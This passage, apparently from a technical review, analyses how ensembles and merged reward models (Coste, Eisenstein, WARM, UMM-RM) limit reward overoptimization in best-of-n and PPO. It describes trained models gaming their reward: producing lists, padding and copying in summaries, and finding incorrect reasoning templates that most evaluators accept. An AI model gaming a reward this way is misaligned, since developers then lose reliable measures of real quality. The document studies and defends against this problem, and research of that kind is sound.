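An older way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues, whose best-of-n and PPO curves appeared earlier, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest of the five, which they call worst-case optimization.
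- The mean minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the score when the models disagree.

Suppose four models score an answer at about 2 and the fifth scores it at 5. Its mean is 2.6, higher than that of a second answer that all five score at 2.3. The second rule uses the lowest score, so the first answer gets about 2. The third rule, with a multiplier of 0.5, gives it about 1.9. Under both of these rules, the second answer ranks higher.

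With best-of-n, the two conservative rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. The mean also avoided it with clean labels, but not when the researchers had flipped 25% of them. At n = 12,500, the ensembles had a gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, part of the gain came from avoiding a decline, because the single models' gold reward had already fallen from its peak.

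With PPO, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only detect a mistake if its members disagree about it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement. They pretrained five versions of a language model, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each version into five reward models. Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretraining runs picked different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time.

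Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more with one another than with models from other runs, including about answers that those other models rated poorly. Ensembles that mix pretraining runs should therefore work better, and they did. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, answers chosen by an average single reward model beat the reference model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one from five runs raised it to 90%. The researchers tested only up to n = 64. With PPO, which moved the model much further, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell as training continued, even with ensembles, though this happened least often with the mixed ones.

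Some errors survived in every ensemble. After PPO training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, where people did not favor lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but are often overconfident about answers far from the training data.

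They documented these habits only in models trained with PPO, but best-of-n can also amplify those that are already common in the reference model. If the reference model writes a list 8% of the time and every reward model always prefers lists, best-of-16 will return a list 74% of the time.

The formula for random noise shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. If k reward models have errors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

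ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

The variance never drops below ρ, no matter how many models a developer adds. The table gives the expected gold gain of best-of-16 when true quality also has variance 1. With no error, the gain would be 1.77.

| Reward models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 1.43 | 1.28 |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that when judges are correlated, information does not grow proportionately with the number of votes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that optimizing a proxy close enough to the gold reward also improves the gold reward, and derived a rate at which averaging more reward models helps. But averaging can bring the proxy that close only if the models' errors cancel.

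Using different language models as judges doesn't guarantee this either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined judgments of several evaluators. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising. The model had found templates for incorrect reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

### Merging the reward models

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation per answer as a single one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores, so only one model has to run. Its reward models differ in data order and training settings, and start from different checkpoints of one fine-tuning run.

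WARM improved summaries in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A model trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, averaging ten reward models instead of two raised the peak of a separate control reward and delayed its decline, but did not prevent it. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights also handles wrong labels better than averaging scores, because each model memorizes mislabeled examples differently and weight averaging tends to keep only what the models share.

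The reward models that WARM averages can share a bias. Weight averaging works only for models that share a pretraining run, so WARM cannot use ensembles that mix pretraining runs, which did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside one reward model. They copy parts of each layer into eight "experts", train them on preference data, and merge them back into a model of the original size. One expert, which is active for every token, gets 75% of the weight in the merge. They tune the weights of the other seven on 1,000 preference pairs.

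The merged reward model was tested only with PPO, on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged one, it peaked higher and declined much less. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the answers produced with the merged model in 36.4% of cases and those produced with the ordinary one in 21.3%, with the rest tied. The merged model had a smaller lead over an ensemble that averaged four reward models, 22.0% to 17.6%, and a variant of the method that used fewer experts in training lost to the ensemble. The merged model scored answers as fast as a single reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

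The baseline in these tests was weak. The ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer in 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing, while the merged model picked it in 57.6%. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their biases.

### Correcting the score in a search over settings

None of these papers applied its remedy to merge coefficients or extrapolation strengths.

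| Remedy | Tested with best-of-n | Tested with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | Yes | No, though a related training method exists |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | Theory only | No |
| Caution | Yes | No |
| Ensembles | Yes | Yes |
| WARM | Yes | Yes |
| UMM-RM | No | Yes |

InferenceTimePessimism cannot be applied directly to a search over settings, because it needs many samples from a reference distribution and the search compares only a handful of settings. An ensemble is easier to adapt. For each setting, the developer can average each reward model's scores over the prompts and subtract that model's average at the starting setting, so that every model's average starts at zero. The developer can then choose the setting whose lowest adjusted average across the models is highest.

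In the earlier model of extrapolation, gold reward peaks at α = 0.5 with a gain of 0.25, and each reward model adds a bonus of bα. With three reward models whose b values are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, choosing α by their mean score gives α = 0.83 and a gain of 0.14. Choosing by the lowest of their average scores gives α = 0.5 and the full gain, because one of the models is unbiased. If all three biases were 0.5 larger, the lowest average would give α = 0.75 and a gain of 0.19, while the mean would give a lower gold reward than no extrapolation. Using the lowest average therefore removes the effect of differences between the reward models' biases, but not the effect of the bias they share.

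Caution might also help, since answers that grow much longer or stranger as α increases should become harder to predict. But its penalty would also grow for real improvements in style, so it could stop the search too early.

Compute is a smaller obstacle here than in best-of-n, because the developer needs scores only during the search and can therefore use large, separately pretrained reward models, which are the least likely to share errors.
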